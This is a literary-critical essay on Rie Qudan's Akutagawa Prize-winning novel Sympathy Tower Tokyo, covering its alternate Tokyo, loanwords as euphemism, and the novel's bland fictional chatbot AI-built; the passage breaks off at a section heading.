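# AI, Language and Euphemism in Rie Qudan's Novel Sympathy Tower Tokyo

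## The novel and its imagined Tokyo

*Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is a short novel by the Japanese writer Rie Qudan about a luxurious high-rise prison in the middle of Tokyo and the architect who designs it. The Japanese original, *Tōkyō-to Dōjō-tō* (東京都同情塔), came out in January 2024 and the English translation in 2025. The story runs from 2026 to 2030, in a Japan where the pitying, Latin-style term *Homo miserabilis* has replaced "criminal" and people routinely ask a chatbot to help them write. Reviewers tend to treat the novel as more about language than about prisons.

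### The author and the prize

Qudan was born in 1990 in Urawa, in Saitama Prefecture. Before she published fiction, according to her online profile, she worked as an assistant in a university research office and then, after moving to Ishikawa Prefecture in 2014, taught at a business college and worked part-time in a second-hand bookshop. Her first novella, *Bad Music*, won a new writers' award in 2021. *Schoolgirl*, which reworks a 1939 story by Osamu Dazai, was shortlisted for the Akutagawa Prize in 2022, and *Horses that Write Poems* won another new writers' prize in 2023.

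*Sympathy Tower Tokyo* first ran in the literary magazine *Shinchō*. Shinchōsha published the book version, *東京都同情塔*, which the National Diet Library's catalogue lists at 143 pages. Kimie Itakura noted in *Qudan Rie* (2025), an interview for Nippon.com, that translations appeared in South Korea, Taiwan, France, Italy and Germany before the English one. Jesse Kirkwood's English version came out in Britain in August 2025 and in the United States that September. According to the National Diet Library, the Japanese paperback of May 2026 adds a conversation between Qudan and Yūko Nagayama, who works in architecture, the profession the novel describes.

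In January 2024 the novel won the 170th Akutagawa Prize, probably the best-known literary award in Japan. The prize dates from 1935 and commemorates the short-story writer Ryūnosuke Akutagawa. According to the 2024 plan of its organiser, the Society for the Promotion of Japanese Literature (日本文学振興会, *令和６年度事業計画*), it goes twice a year to a promising new writer for literary fiction published in a magazine. The plan limits entries, as a rule, to about 250 manuscript sheets of 400 characters, or some 100,000 characters, which is roughly novella length. The winner receives a watch and one million yen. The prize brings a lot of publicity for an award given to newcomers for short works, and Qudan drew a good deal more when she said at the press conference that she had used generative AI for part of the text.

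### The story and who tells it

In 2026 the authorities plan a new kind of prison in Shinjuku Gyoen, a large garden in central Tokyo, and architects compete to design it. The idea comes from Masaki Seto, a self-styled "happiness scholar", whose book *Homo Miserabilis: The New Subjects of Our Sympathy* presents criminals as victims of unhappy circumstances who deserve comfort.

Sara Machina (Makina Sara in Japanese order and the usual spelling), the central character, is 37 and already successful. She has her own firm in Tokyo after years as an assistant in New York. She wants the tower commission but has doubts about it. M. A. Orthofer's review *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* (Complete Review, 2025) traces these to the tower's purpose and its name. Her history bears on her doubts about the purpose, since a boyfriend raped her when she was young and nobody accepted her account of it.

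While working on her proposal, she becomes involved with Takt (Tōjō Takuto), who is about fifteen years younger and sells clothes in an expensive boutique on Omotesandō, a fashionable shopping avenue. *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, Nippon.com's review, describes how Sara sees him through the shop window, walks in on instinct and starts talking to him. ArtReview's critic calls Takt her lover, but *Akutagawa Prize #170*, a University of Oregon blog post by a translator who worked from the Japanese text, finds it unclear whether they ever sleep together. Takt matters to the plot because he dislikes the tower's official English name and supplies the Japanese one that Sara can bear to work under. She enters the competition and wins.

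By 2030 the tower is finished and, at 71 storeys, is the third-tallest building in the city. Takt works there as a "supporter", which the Publishers Weekly review *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* (2025) describes as a euphemism for guard. The residents live so comfortably that they do not want to leave. Outside there are protests and a bomb threat, and people online call Sara both a goddess and a witch. She has withdrawn to a hotel and avoids nearly everyone. Max Klein, an American journalist who describes himself as third-rate, comes to write about the building. Takt shows him round, and Sara grants him an interview, though she can hardly stand his smell. The novel ends with Sara standing in front of her tower.

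Sara and Takt both narrate in the first person. Sara opens the book with long internal monologues, often while Takt sleeps nearby. Takt takes over in the middle, and from then on the reader also sees Sara from outside, as a talkative and rather pitiable woman. The novel presents other voices through documents. Seto writes a foreword in 2026 for a special edition of his treatise, and Klein writes an August 2030 article titled "Between Sympathy Tower Tokyo and Tōkyō-to Dōjō-tō". The novel also includes e-mails and exchanges with a chatbot called AI-built, which Takt asks to turn Klein's article "into natural Japanese".

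This arrangement makes it hard to attribute any opinion in the book to Qudan herself. Everyone who argues about the tower has a stake in it or a flaw that counts against them. Klein, the clearest case, is the only character who openly objects that criminals now live better than anyone else, as the Oregon translator points out, but Qudan dwells so long on how fat, ugly and smelly he is that she may well mean to undercut him. Readers learn Seto's ideas only from his own promotional prose.

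### Hadid's stadium, cancelled and built

The novel's Tokyo differs from the real one before the story starts. In November 2012 a jury under the architect Tadao Ando chose a design by Zaha Hadid, the Iraqi-British architect, for a new National Stadium, which was to be the main venue of the 2020 Olympics. Architectural Record described it as an 80,000-seat arena in the shape of a stingray, twenty storeys high. Critics objected to its effect on the landscape and, increasingly, to its price. The estimate rose from 130 billion yen in 2012 to 252 billion by July 2015, partly because of the giant steel structures in the roof, according to *Japanese PM Abe Announces Withdrawal of Controversial New National Stadium Plan* (2015), a report in the construction-industry daily DECN. In a statement that Archinect summarised, Hadid's office denied that the design as such had driven up the costs.

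Prime Minister Shinzō Abe cancelled the plan on 17 July 2015, partly for political reasons. *Japan to scrap Olympic stadium plans, start over* (2015), a Reuters report in The Himalayan Times, described public anger over the stadium as a liability for Abe while he was pushing unpopular defence bills through parliament. A design by Kengo Kuma won a second competition on 22 December 2015, according to the research institute Tobunken's *Plan for New National Stadium Reviewed* (2021). Construction ran from 1 December 2016 to 30 November 2019. The International Paralympic Committee puts the final cost at 156.9 billion yen, about 95 billion below the last estimate for Hadid's stadium. The pandemic then delayed the Games until 2021.

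In the novel, Hadid's stadium is built despite the complaints about money, and the Games take place in 2020, in the middle of the pandemic. Qudan does not announce the change. Early in the book, Sara looks out over the city and recalls that the design nearly fell through, but to her the outcome was never in doubt: "The stadium would be built because it had to be built." Abigail Nussbaum quotes the line in *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan, translated by Jesse Kirkwood* (2026), a review first published in the magazine *Locus*, and remarks that Japanese readers will know at once that they are in an alternate world. But in an interview with Korea JoongAng Daily, *Society, crime and punishment critiqued in Japanese author Rie Kudan's 'Sympathy Tower Tokyo'*, Qudan recalled with delight that some of them had believed Hadid built the real stadium and had gone to the site to check.

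Qudan makes the National Stadium the cause of what follows in the novel. *Without Zaha Hadid's stadium in Tokyo, the Sympathy Tower would never have existed* (2025), an interview with Qudan in the Italian architecture magazine Domus, opens with the passage in which Seto speaks about his treatise at the launch of the tower project. "If the National Stadium hadn't been built, I wouldn't have finished the book," he says. The tower, in turn, would not exist without the treatise. The foreword of 2026 marks the book's tenth anniversary, which would date the book to about 2016, soon after work on the stadium began. Seto must therefore have been moved by the decision to build, or by the building site, and not by the finished arena. The link between stadium and treatise also rests on Seto's word alone, and he is prone to grand statements.

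Sara extends the connection to the design itself. She asks people to picture the stadium and her tower, or Hadid and herself, as "a parent and child who closely resemble one another". She considers the stadium too beautiful to become an Olympic embarrassment and believes it has a will of its own that guides the city. In her view, architecture "should show cities where to go". This is arrogant, as Sara often is in the novel. At one point she says, "Democracy can't foresee the future. I can." In the real Tokyo, public opinion overruled Hadid, so the fictional stadium gives Sara a precedent that doesn't exist in reality.

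Nussbaum thinks the novel's deeper change to history is in the national mood. The real public turned against an extravagant building and settled for a practical one, whereas Qudan's public lets a single work of advocacy remake its cities, society and language. Qudan, however, told Domus that she saw little difference between the two Tokyos: "Neither city is particularly empathetic or courageous." On that view, the people who build the tower are no kinder than their real counterparts, and their new vocabulary of sympathy doesn't prove that they feel any.

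### From criminal justice to language

Qudan has given two different accounts of how the book began. In World Literature Today's *Both Freed and Constrained by Words*, she said she had first expected to write about "the criminal justice system or law". Then she chose an architect as her protagonist and started reading books by architects, and "it became a tale of language". She told Itakura that at the outset she knew only that the story would concern architecture and language, and that the phrase "the return of the Tower of Babel" came to her before the rest. The phrase remains in the opening lines, where Sara predicts that the tower will throw the language into disarray, as God did to the builders' language in Genesis.

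These accounts are not fully consistent, though both include the stacks of architects' books she read. Her remarks elsewhere support the first. Asked by the Korea JoongAng Daily where *Homo miserabilis* came from, she named *Homo Sacer* (1995), by the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. Its title refers to a figure in Roman law whom anyone may kill without punishment but nobody may sacrifice in a ritual. She also named *Prison Circle* (2020), Kaori Sakagami's documentary about life inside Japanese prisons, and told Domus that the book's starting point was the assassination of Abe in 2022. All of these concern crime and how a society treats offenders rather than buildings. Perhaps the "outset" she described to Itakura was when she sat down to write, after she had already done the reading on prisons.

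Architects' books turned Qudan's novel about prisons into one about words because, she told Domus, they set her thinking about "the relationship between visible constructions and invisible words". This idea enters the story through Sara, who imagines herself as constructed out of words and her buildings as versions of herself. Qudan also had a personal reason, telling World Literature Today that since her debut in 2021 she had felt a gap between her private feelings and what she said in public as an author, as though she were shutting herself in "a prison of language". She acknowledged that Sara's conflicts reflect her own "in some measure", though this does not mean she shares Sara's opinions.

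The change of subject shows in the book. Orthofer found that it goes in too many directions, and the Oregon translator thought that its debate about crime never gets past what most people have heard by the end of high school. Both complaints make sense for a novel that was first meant to be about punishment and kept the prison after its focus changed.

Qudan told Itakura that Yukio Mishima's *The Temple of the Golden Pavilion* (1956) had also shaped the novel. Mishima based his book on a real case in which a young Buddhist monk burned down a famous temple in Kyoto, and his narrator destroys the building because its beauty torments him. Qudan had been devoted to Mishima since she was fourteen, when she had stopped going to school and found a film of him debating radical students. She did not explain what she took from the book, but a teacher's handout from Imabari Nishi High School in Ehime,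 *芥川賞作品を読んでみよう* (2024), suggests one answer. It notes that Qudan's text refers to Mishima's novel and compares the two plots: Mishima's temple has to burn, while Qudan's tower rises, with hints that it will one day fall. The comparison also works for Sara, who judges both buildings and people by their looks and cannot bear to see anything ugly.

### Two ways of writing a word

The novel's quarrel over language depends on a feature of Japanese that English lacks, the mixing of several scripts in a single sentence. Kanji, characters originally borrowed from Chinese, show meaning as well as sound. Katakana shows only sound, and writers use it mainly for foreign words, names, onomatopoeia and scientific terms. The novel's Japanese title includes *dōjō*, the word for sympathy or pity. In kanji it is 同情, and a reader sees "same" followed by "feeling". In katakana it is ドージョー, which gives only the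 pronunciation. The Japanese edition prints its whole title in both scripts. Little is lost when *dōjō* is written in katakana, because every Japanese reader already knows the word, but a reader who does not know the English word behind シンパシー (*shinpashī*, "sympathy") has only the sound to go on.

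## Loanwords as euphemism

People seldom take offence at a word they know only by its sound, and much of Sara's objection to katakana starts from this. Early in the novel, she spends about a page listing Japanese expressions and the loanwords that have replaced them, ending with the word for "criminal". She treats all these changes as a single process in which mild foreign words replace plain Japanese ones.

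A euphemism is a milder expression that people use in place of one they find harsh, shameful or offensive. Euphemisms soften the tone, but they can affect meaning in different ways. Some change only the label and keep the same meaning. Others are vaguer, so the listener learns less. Still others sort people in a new way, so anyone who uses them accepts a claim that the old word did not contain. Sara's list includes all three kinds, and her argument fits some entries much better than others.

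### The replaced words

Reviewers have together reproduced much of the list. Complete Review gives the pairs for foreign workers and criminals. Hoyt, in *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan, translated by Jesse Kirkwood (Penguin)*, adds those for mothers, spouses and disabled people. Erin, a blogger, discusses the pair for child neglect in *#WITMonth*. The example about toilets comes from an incident at work that Sara remembers.

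| Older expression | Literal sense | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| *gaikokujin rōdōsha* (外国人労働者) | foreign labourer | *fōrin wākāzu* ("foreign workers") |
| *boshi katei no hahaoya* (母子家庭の母親) | mother of a mother-and-child household | *shinguru mazā* ("single mother") |
| *haigūsha* (配偶者) | spouse | *pātonā* ("partner") |
| *shōgaisha* (障害者) | person with an impediment | *difarentorī eiburudo* ("differently abled") |
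| *ikuji hōki* (育児放棄) | abandonment of child-rearing | *negurekuto* ("neglect") |
| *zenseibetsu toire* (全性別トイレ) | all-gender toilet | *jendāresu toire* ("genderless toilet") |
| *hanzaisha* (犯罪者) | person who commits a crime | *homo mizerabirisu* (*Homo miserabilis*) |

The older phrase for "foreign workers" and its katakana replacement refer to the same people, and either can be used to criticise how Japan treats them. The new phrase may be a little more polite, since *rōdōsha* perhaps suggests manual labour more than *wākāzu* does, but it seems to hide nothing from anyone who knows the two English words.

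Sara once wrote *zenseibetsu toire* (a toilet for every gender) on the plans for a hall, and someone changed it to *jendāresu toire* (a toilet where gender doesn't matter). According to Nussbaum, a young colleague considers the first phrase outdated and insensitive. But that phrase was already inclusive and had nothing harsh in it to soften, so the replacement hardly counts as a euphemism. The two phrases describe the same room in slightly different ways. Both also end in *toire*, a loanword shortened from the English "toilet" and so familiar that it was left unchanged.

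"Neglect" is the best example for Sara's argument. Readers can see from the characters of *ikuji hōki* that someone was supposed to bring up a child and gave up doing it, while *negurekuto* means almost nothing to a person without English. Erin asks whether the two can really mean the same thing or whether the loanword just takes away the shock. It probably does lessen the shock for most readers. But how vague the word is depends on who hears it, and a social worker might answer that "neglect" is the better term because it also covers parents who stay with a child and fail to feed it.

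Kirkus Reviews calls *Homo miserabilis* a euphemism for criminals, which is fair as a description of its tone, but Complete Review points out that it replaces the old word with a completely different concept, far more so than other terms on the list. *Hanzaisha* means only a person who has committed a crime. The new term also implies that an unhappy environment drove the person to it and that the person deserves sympathy. Someone who rejects this theory can still talk about *fōrin wākāzu*, but cannot seriously call a burglar *Homo miserabilis* without conceding the argument. The term doesn't fit a burglar from a happy home unless the speaker can find some unhappiness in his life. Sara usually complains that loanwords are empty, but the problem with this one is that its meaning includes too much.

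Some of the other replacements reclassify people in ways that many would welcome. *Pātonā*, unlike *haigūsha*, covers unmarried couples, so it is useful to those who cannot or do not want to marry, regardless of the script it is written in. "Differently abled" rejects the idea of an impediment. Both entries support Nussbaum's suspicion that by equating inclusive language with meaningless language, the novel has implications Qudan may not have intended.

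### Why the borrowed words sound mild

Sara's argument rests on the broad claim that "words determine our reality", which she applies even to teeth. In the opening scene, in Anna Slashcheva's Russian translation (2026), she stands in a hotel shower and reflects that people who care about hygiene no longer brush their teeth but remove plaque. She reasons that old words like "toothbrush" do nothing for the dental health of future generations, and wonders whether dentists profit from keeping them in use. The passage is comic, but it also suggests that she doesn't mind a new expression if it is more exact than the old one.

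She also observes, in a passage translated in Nippon.com's review *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, that people sometimes switch to loanwords to avoid discriminatory expressions, and that these come across as "mild or euphemistic". She finds it funny how often this settles everything: "When they're unsure what to do, people reach straight for a foreign word."

Sara does not explain in that passage why the loanwords sound mild. The translator Glynne Walley writes in *Akutagawa Prize #170* that they are neutral only because most people hardly understand them. In the journal article *Tokyo Sympathy Tower by Qudan Rie*, Borkina (2026) likewise calls them sterile and sees neutrality as their main advantage. If this explanation is right, Sara can conclude that each replacement hides what the old word named, and that Japanese grows weaker as the replacements add up.

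The claims about reality and emptiness are hard to reconcile, because a word that means almost nothing to people can hardly determine their reality. Sara could answer that the harm comes from losing the old word. This works for neglect, because people may think less about what the parents did if nobody says *ikuji hōki* any more. It doesn't work for *Homo miserabilis*, which changes how the public sees criminals because the term does mean something to them.

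Evidence on how well Japanese speakers understand loanwords partly supports her. In the early 2000s the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (NINJAL) tested the public on 398 loanwords. Makirō Tanaka, who analysed the results in *外来語の定着度データの分析*, found that people had come across many of the words, understood far fewer and used fewer still. He counted a loanword as established only if at least 75 per cent of people understood it. The words were probably harder than average, because the research contributed to a campaign to replace difficult loanwords in public documents, such as *autosōshingu* ("outsourcing") with *gaibu itaku*. Some will have become familiar since then. NINJAL's follow-up of February 2023, which Tanaka, Kuya and Aizawa (2024) describe in *現代日本語における外来語使用実態調査（2023年2月調査）の概要と分析事例*, covered only 22 words.

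In a postal survey in February 2025, NINJAL asked whether loanwords soften a message. The report, Asahi (2026), *外来語に関する意識調査（2025年2月調査）報告書*, covers 1,092 replies from a sample of 3,000 people aged 15 and over. From a list of possible advantages of loanwords, 26.2 per cent of respondents chose softening blunt expressions and 21.8 per cent chose removing the dark image of an older word with the same meaning; they could choose both. So a sizeable minority recognises the effect that Sara describes. More respondents chose the ability to express new things (49.5 per cent) or ease of communication (45.3 per cent), and the latter is close to the opposite of her view. The survey did not include a question on whether loanwords soften a message because people don't understand them.

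In Asahi's figures, only 8.9 per cent of respondents aged 15 to 19 saw the removal of a dark image as an advantage of loanwords, against 25.4 per cent of those aged 70 and over. Perhaps the teenagers never knew the older words well enough to find them dark, but this is a guess, since the survey included only 56 teenagers.

Walley compares the novel's loanwords with a theory of Akira Yanabu (1928–2018), a scholar of translation. In the Meiji era (1868–1912), Japanese translators needed words for many Western concepts. Yanabu argues that the words that caught on did so more because they were vague than because they were accurate. In *Translation in Japan*, Yanabu (2009) calls this the "cassette effect", after an older meaning of "cassette", a small jewel box. People cannot see into the box, so they assume that it holds something splendid. His examples include *keizai* ("economy"), a four-character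 phrase shortened to two. He writes that many Japanese cannot work out the meaning from those two characters and learn it at school or from context.

The theory helps to explain why people would take up a word they only half understand, but it gives less support to the rest of Sara's case. Yanabu's opaque words impress people, while the ones on her list are supposed to soothe them. A bigger problem for her is that two of his examples, *keizai* and *tetsugaku* ("philosophy"), are kanji words. Yanabu traces the early prestige of kanji in Japan to their arrival as an emblem of advanced Chinese civilisation. If kanji compounds can be just as opaque as loanwords, katakana can't be the cause of the problem.

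Yanabu also doesn't think the effect is all bad. He thinks any encounter with something foreign begins with not understanding it, and that people gradually give the word a meaning, though not always the original one. On that view, *pātonā* could start out with almost no meaning and become an ordinary Japanese word. Borkina, who also applies Yanabu's ideas to the novel, is more pessimistic. She thinks the katakana words help create a new, universal reality and make it effortless to govern.

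### One tower, two names

Sara finds the tower's official name, Sympathy Tower Tokyo, harder to bear than anything on the list. Reviewers differ on who thought of it. Nippon.com's review says Sara did, in a flash of inspiration. Walley says it was the government, Complete Review says it was the project's "Stakeholders", and Suter, in *Little Idiosyncrasies and Large Language Models*, says it was the development company.

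The opening pages show that Sara did not name the tower. In Slashcheva's translation, she reflects that naming a building is not part of an architect's job and that she has no power to change the name. She wonders who came up with it and settles on a group of experts, whom she imagines deliberating at length only to pick something fit for a resort hotel. It is understandable to credit Sara with the name, because it comes to her suddenly in the shower as if she had just invented it. It is less clear whether the experts worked for the government or a developer.

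Standing there, Sara remembers an earlier case. In 1958 the public's favourite name for Tokyo's new television tower was Shōwa Tower, after the imperial era of the time. The naming committee chose Tokyo Tower, which had come thirteenth, because one member insisted on it. Sara takes this as proof that the Japanese already wanted to be rid of their own language. But she also admits that Shōwa Tower would sound like a relic today and that most people now think Tokyo Tower is the only possible name. Straight after this, she boasts that she can see the future and democracy can't. The example works against her, since the imposed loanword turned out rather well.

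She dislikes katakana so much that she cannot write its simple strokes neatly, explaining that "my loathing twisted them out of shape". Erin quotes her comparing the characters to "a bunch of hastily built prefab huts". Her secretary advised her to put the loanword for "architects" in the firm's name to help it compete internationally, but Borkina notes that the name is entirely in kanji.

Takt finds the official name "hideously lame" and proposes Tōkyō-to Dōjō-tō instead. Borkina admires its symmetry. The two halves have the same number of syllables, and the first ends in *to* ("metropolis") while the second ends in a long *tō* ("tower"). Each half is written with three kanji, 東京都 and 同情塔. She also notices that Takt, who restores the kanji, cannot read a long run of them himself. In the last third of the book, his own name changes from kanji to katakana, which she reads as a loss of self.

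Sara says she would be happy to design a building with Takt's name. He advises her to use it wherever she goes and, in the passage Complete Review quotes, expects it to last if it suits the tower better than the official one. According to Hoyt, she keeps using the kanji name during construction, and it overtakes the official katakana one. Yanabu's theory that vague words spread best would predict the opposite. Walley argues that the English words meant too little to ordinary citizens for them to bother with. Vagueness can evidently also hinder a word's spread, and the public in the novel is less keen to abandon Japanese than Sara feared. Promotion by the building's famous architect must also have helped the kanji name.

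Her victory changes little, however, because both names mean "sympathy tower". Sara tells Takt that what bothers her is "having the English word 'sympathy' in there", and the kanji do let every reader see the idea and reject it if they like. The sense of pity in *dōjō* also makes the name a little blunter. But neither name contains the word "prison". ArtReview describes how a theorist, the government and then the architect turn a prison into a "sympathy tower". The kanji name keeps that euphemism, and Sara spreads it.

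Critics disagree about how deep Sara's objection goes. Walley finds that she never questions the principle of replacing "criminal" with *Homo miserabilis* and objects only to the vagueness and elitism of katakana. According to Borkina, Sara attacks the term as artificial and Seto's whole idea as morally doubtful. The translations do not settle the question. In the English that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Sara's instincts are "telling me the tower shouldn't exist". In Slashcheva's Russian, her body rejects the words of the name a moment later.

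Sara most fears that the nation will be lost along with the language. While complaining to Takt about the English word, she wonders aloud whether she sounds like a nationalist, which she does a little, and then tells him she can see a future where the Japanese "abandon their own language and stop being Japanese altogether". Walley remarks drily that equating Japaneseness with a pure Japanese language is not new. The wish to drop the language also has a precedent. Erin recalls that after the Second World War the writer Naoya Shiga suggested replacing Japanese with French. Borkina is more sympathetic to Sara and connects her fear with *kotodama*, an old belief that words have a soul that lives only in Japanese.

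The history of kanji is a good reason to doubt that purity and nationhood go together, since Japanese speakers took a whole writing system from China and stayed Japanese. The Spectator's *Culture clash* (2025) adds that kanji may carry prejudice and the burdens of the past as well as tradition. *Shōgaisha* is a fair example because one of its characters means harm.

Suter thinks that the novel "largely espouses" Sara's purism, but Qudan told World Literature Today that katakana has become "more natural, more 'Japanese'" to her. She said that younger people go out of their way to use it, that most new apartment blocks have katakana names, and that she no longer sees much resistance of Sara's kind. NINJAL's figures suggest that the resistance persists, mostly among older people. In Asahi's survey, 49.9 per cent of respondents favoured a further increase in loanwords and 48.7 per cent did not.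 Only 29.4 per cent of those aged 70 and over were in favour, against 60.9 per cent of those aged 35 to 39, Sara's age group when she designs the tower. Qudan is right, though, that loanwords are hard to miss. In the survey, 90.7 per cent said that they often or sometimes noticed heavy use of them, up from 81.2 per cent in 2003, as reported in Masao Aizawa's *外来語の現状に対する意識*, although the answer options differed slightly.

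Qudan shares one of Sara's worries. She told Korea JoongAng Daily that she is always uneasy about political correctness "limiting our language and ultimately the human mind". Her concern is about what people feel able to say, and it would apply equally if all the approved words were in kanji.

### The plain word that failed

Sara's own experience is the hardest case for her argument. In the shower, the official name feels to her like a rape, and the comparison reminds her of when her boyfriend, who was stronger than she was, raped her in high school. In Slashcheva's translation, she said again and again that he had raped her. He denied it, and the people who heard them both decided that there had been no rape, because she was going out with him, loved him and had invited him home. In the English text she "lacked the words to make people see that he'd raped her".

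No loanword played any part in this. The girl used the plain word "rape", but her listeners refused to apply it to a man whom his victim loved. She needed people to draw the boundaries of the word differently, yet Sara distrusts that kind of reclassification when it is done in katakana. Walley reads her history as a reason for her to want language remade to include what happened to her. Nussbaum goes further and argues that the force of language has traumatised Sara more than the rape itself. Nussbaum compares her to a woman in Seto's treatise who turns out to be Takt's mother. As a teenager, pregnant by a much older man who had left her, Takt's mother tried to get an abortion, but the words that would have explained her situation to the doctors "simply lay out of her grasp".

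The assault also shows that the claim "words determine our reality" is too strong. Sara states the rape as a fact. Her listeners' choice of words determined what everyone accepted and spared the boyfriend any punishment, but it didn't change what he had done. Her experience better fits the weaker premise that words determine what other people will acknowledge. That premise also gives her equal reason to welcome new words and defend old ones.

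In the shower, Sara decides that since officially nobody raped her, she has no right to say that the tower's name feels like rape, and that doing so would disrespect real victims. Then it occurs to her that, now that she is an adult with a good command of words, she could correct the record. She would only have to say that she had not loved him, and "there was no rape" would become "there was". She would have to lie to get people to accept the true word, and she asks herself whether that is allowed.

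## The chatbot AI-built and its inoffensive language

Sara worries about words on her own and also takes those worries to AI-built, the novel's version of ChatGPT. Complete Review quotes a line in which AI has replaced "the majority of jobs" by 2030, though a guard and a journalist in the novel still have work.

### What the characters ask it

Sara mostly asks AI-built for facts, such as where a new loanword came from, or thinks aloud to it when the tower troubles her. Takt uses it to translate Klein's article and, according to Publishers Weekly, to tailor his correspondence with Klein. Walley explains in *Akutagawa Prize #170* that AI-built is programmed to choose the most inoffensive and egalitarian language possible.

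AI-built's answers are fluent but seldom help Sara much. Suter finds them too conventional to satisfy Sara and considers Takt the better conversation partner. That seems right, since Takt gives her a name for the tower that she can accept. In an early exchange, which Borkina translates, Sara asks AI-built whether it realises that it is illiterate, and it answers that "as a text-based data-gathering AI model, I am not illiterate". This is true if "illiterate" means unable to process text, but it does not address what Sara presumably means, which is that the chatbot handles words without understanding them.

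### The faults that Sara and Takt find

Sara calls the chatbot "he" and accuses him of mansplaining. In the English translation quoted in *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art* (Thorbecke, 2025), she says he explains "things I hadn't actually asked about". Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, adds that the purpose is to keep users engaged, but Sara mentions no motive in the words quoted. Sara is open to a similar complaint, since Takt remembers that she "talked and talked and talked", as if language could explain everything about her.

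She also accuses AI-built of being so used to "stealing the words of others without repercussion" that it feels no shame. Thorbecke connects the line with the anger of real writers, whose books AI companies used for training without permission or payment. Sara's own complaint has little to do with money. Like everyone, she learned her words from other people, and her head is full of approved terms that somebody else invented, but she worries about them constantly. She objects to a speaker who can use any word without that worry.

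Sara makes a related complaint in a passage translated in Nippon.com's review *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*. However much the chatbot can learn, she thinks, it lacks "the strength to face his own weaknesses" and never doubts what it knows. Its answer about illiteracy is an example. Much later, when Sara has begun to doubt her own existence, AI-built warns her that so much doubt is harmful, as Borkina notes. The advice may be sensible, but AI-built has never shown any doubt itself.

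Nippon.com's reviewer imagines that Qudan thinks the same as Sara. Qudan does seem to have given Sara some of her own irritation. She told reporters that when the AI didn't give the answer she expected, she sometimes put her feelings into the main character's lines. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel* repeats the remark from CNN. But Qudan has also praised ChatGPT in ways that Sara never praises AI-built.

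Takt criticizes AI text as bland. He describes it as "an aggregate of the average hopes and desires of everyone in the world", with as little criticism of anything as possible. When people's hopes conflict, a text meant to please everyone can include only what they share. If one person wants burglars punished and another wants them helped, the text might express a wish for a safe and kind society, which nobody would object to but which gives no guidance on how to treat burglars.

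"Average" is a rather loose description of how chatbots work. A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and its makers then train it further towards answers that people rate highly. The politeness probably comes more from this further training, since an average of everything on the internet would be much ruder.

Takt then begins to pity the chatbot. He calls it a "poor thing", condemned to spend an empty life producing other people's words without knowing what they mean or who they are for. Sara considers it a thief, but Takt sees it as more like a prisoner. He excuses it because others made it what it is, which resembles the reasoning in Seto's theory of crime. But he pities AI-built for understanding nothing, and something that understands nothing can't suffer from the emptiness of its life. Borkina says that Takt himself finds his sympathy strange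 and senseless. ArtReview's critic remarks that sympathy has by this point become something humans perform for the AI.

### How its manner passes to people

When Sara describes her design for the tower, she keeps her doubts to herself and relies on words like "equality", "empathy" and "coexistence". In Nussbaum's account, this pitch reminds Takt of AI-generated text and prompts his remark about average hopes. The comparison is not quite fair, because Sara hides a strong opinion to win the commission, whereas AI-built has no opinion to hide.

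Sara's inner censor, the voice that checks whether each word she thinks is acceptable, may be another effect of AI. Walley takes the novel to imply that she developed it by having to anticipate an AI's objections to the words that came naturally to her. She was already an adult when chatbots spread, so she had a lifetime of speech to correct. Nussbaum suggests an older cause, Sara's terror since the rape of again saying something that leaves her open to abuse.

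Both explanations could be true. The assault would have taught her that people can use her words against her, and the chatbot would then have shown her which words to avoid. Qudan's own experience better fits the cause that predates the chatbot. The pressure "to say the right thing" that she described to World Literature Today began with her debut in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so people can evidently acquire such a censor without AI.

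Several critics think Sara comes to resemble the chatbot more broadly. *Psychopaths and AI never know when to shut up*, in the European Review of Books, finds that she talks more like AI-built the more she uses it, and mentions that she programs herself to sleep for eight hours. When she wants to be affectionate, she tells Takt, "As humans go, you are quite pleasant." Borkina and Walley point to the spelling "Machina", which appears late in the Japanese text and makes her surname, Makina, evoke a machine. Borkina considers the spelling an apt mistake by Klein. Near the end, Sara reflects that she and the AI are "the same, yet, we differ in some respects".

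One such difference is that Sara can fail to speak, while AI-built always has an answer. ArtReview's critic notices that she is increasingly "unable to find the words that would finish her sentence", and that a character in the book defends the possibility "of leaving words unspoken". Sara's sentences would be getting smoother if she were simply turning into a chatbot.

Takt should show AI's influence more fully than Sara does. She calls him an "AI native", someone whose thinking AI helped to form from the start. ArtReview describes AI natives as needy people who expect every question to have an answer. Borkina adds that his name, in katakana, suggests tact, and he does choose his words more easily than Sara. But Walley points out that an AI native should have been comfortable with the name Sympathy Tower Tokyo, yet Takt finds it lame and replaces it. Perhaps younger people are less affected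 than their elders assume. However, Takt later takes a prominent job in the tower and moves his mother in, as though he believed in it after all. Walley reasonably finds him too vaguely drawn to show what growing up with AI does to a person.

### A failed biography and a rude article

Takt tries to write about Sara and his own experiences by feeding his stories into AI-built. "The censor in my head tells me it isn't a biography", he reports, and he complains that it has "no form, no texture, nothing but fucking text". Unlike Sara's censor, which stops words that might offend, Takt's rejects the text for being lifeless, and he swears when he complains about it.

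Takt's failure doesn't prove much about what a machine can write. He is not an author, and handing over a pile of anecdotes in the hope of getting a biography back is close to the use of AI that Qudan likes least. In an NHK interview that Thorbecke summarises, she said the biggest problem is that people turn to AI out of laziness, and warned that this could weaken their ability to think. Takt's own narration gives the reader a recognisable portrait of Sara without AI-built's help, and he still believes in writing that is "unmistakeably the work of a human".

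Max Klein puts himself at the centre of his reporting and enjoys saying what he shouldn't, and social media has branded him a racist. Erin contrasts the chatbot's language, "sanitised but emotionally hollow", with that of Klein's article, which is offensive but could only come from a person. His candour about himself supports her view better than his insults do. He believes that two Japanese women, Naomi and Kyoko, left him because he smelt so bad. He talks about his weaknesses almost constantly, whereas Sara complained that AI-built couldn't face its own.

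Rudeness alone is weak evidence that a writer is human, though. The outrageous reporter who makes himself the story is a stock figure, and a chatbot could imitate one on request. The contrast between Klein's rudeness and AI-built's blandness is also less clear if the article in the Japanese edition is meant to be AI-built's translation, because the chatbot would then have reproduced his rudeness in full.

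### Is inoffensive language empty?

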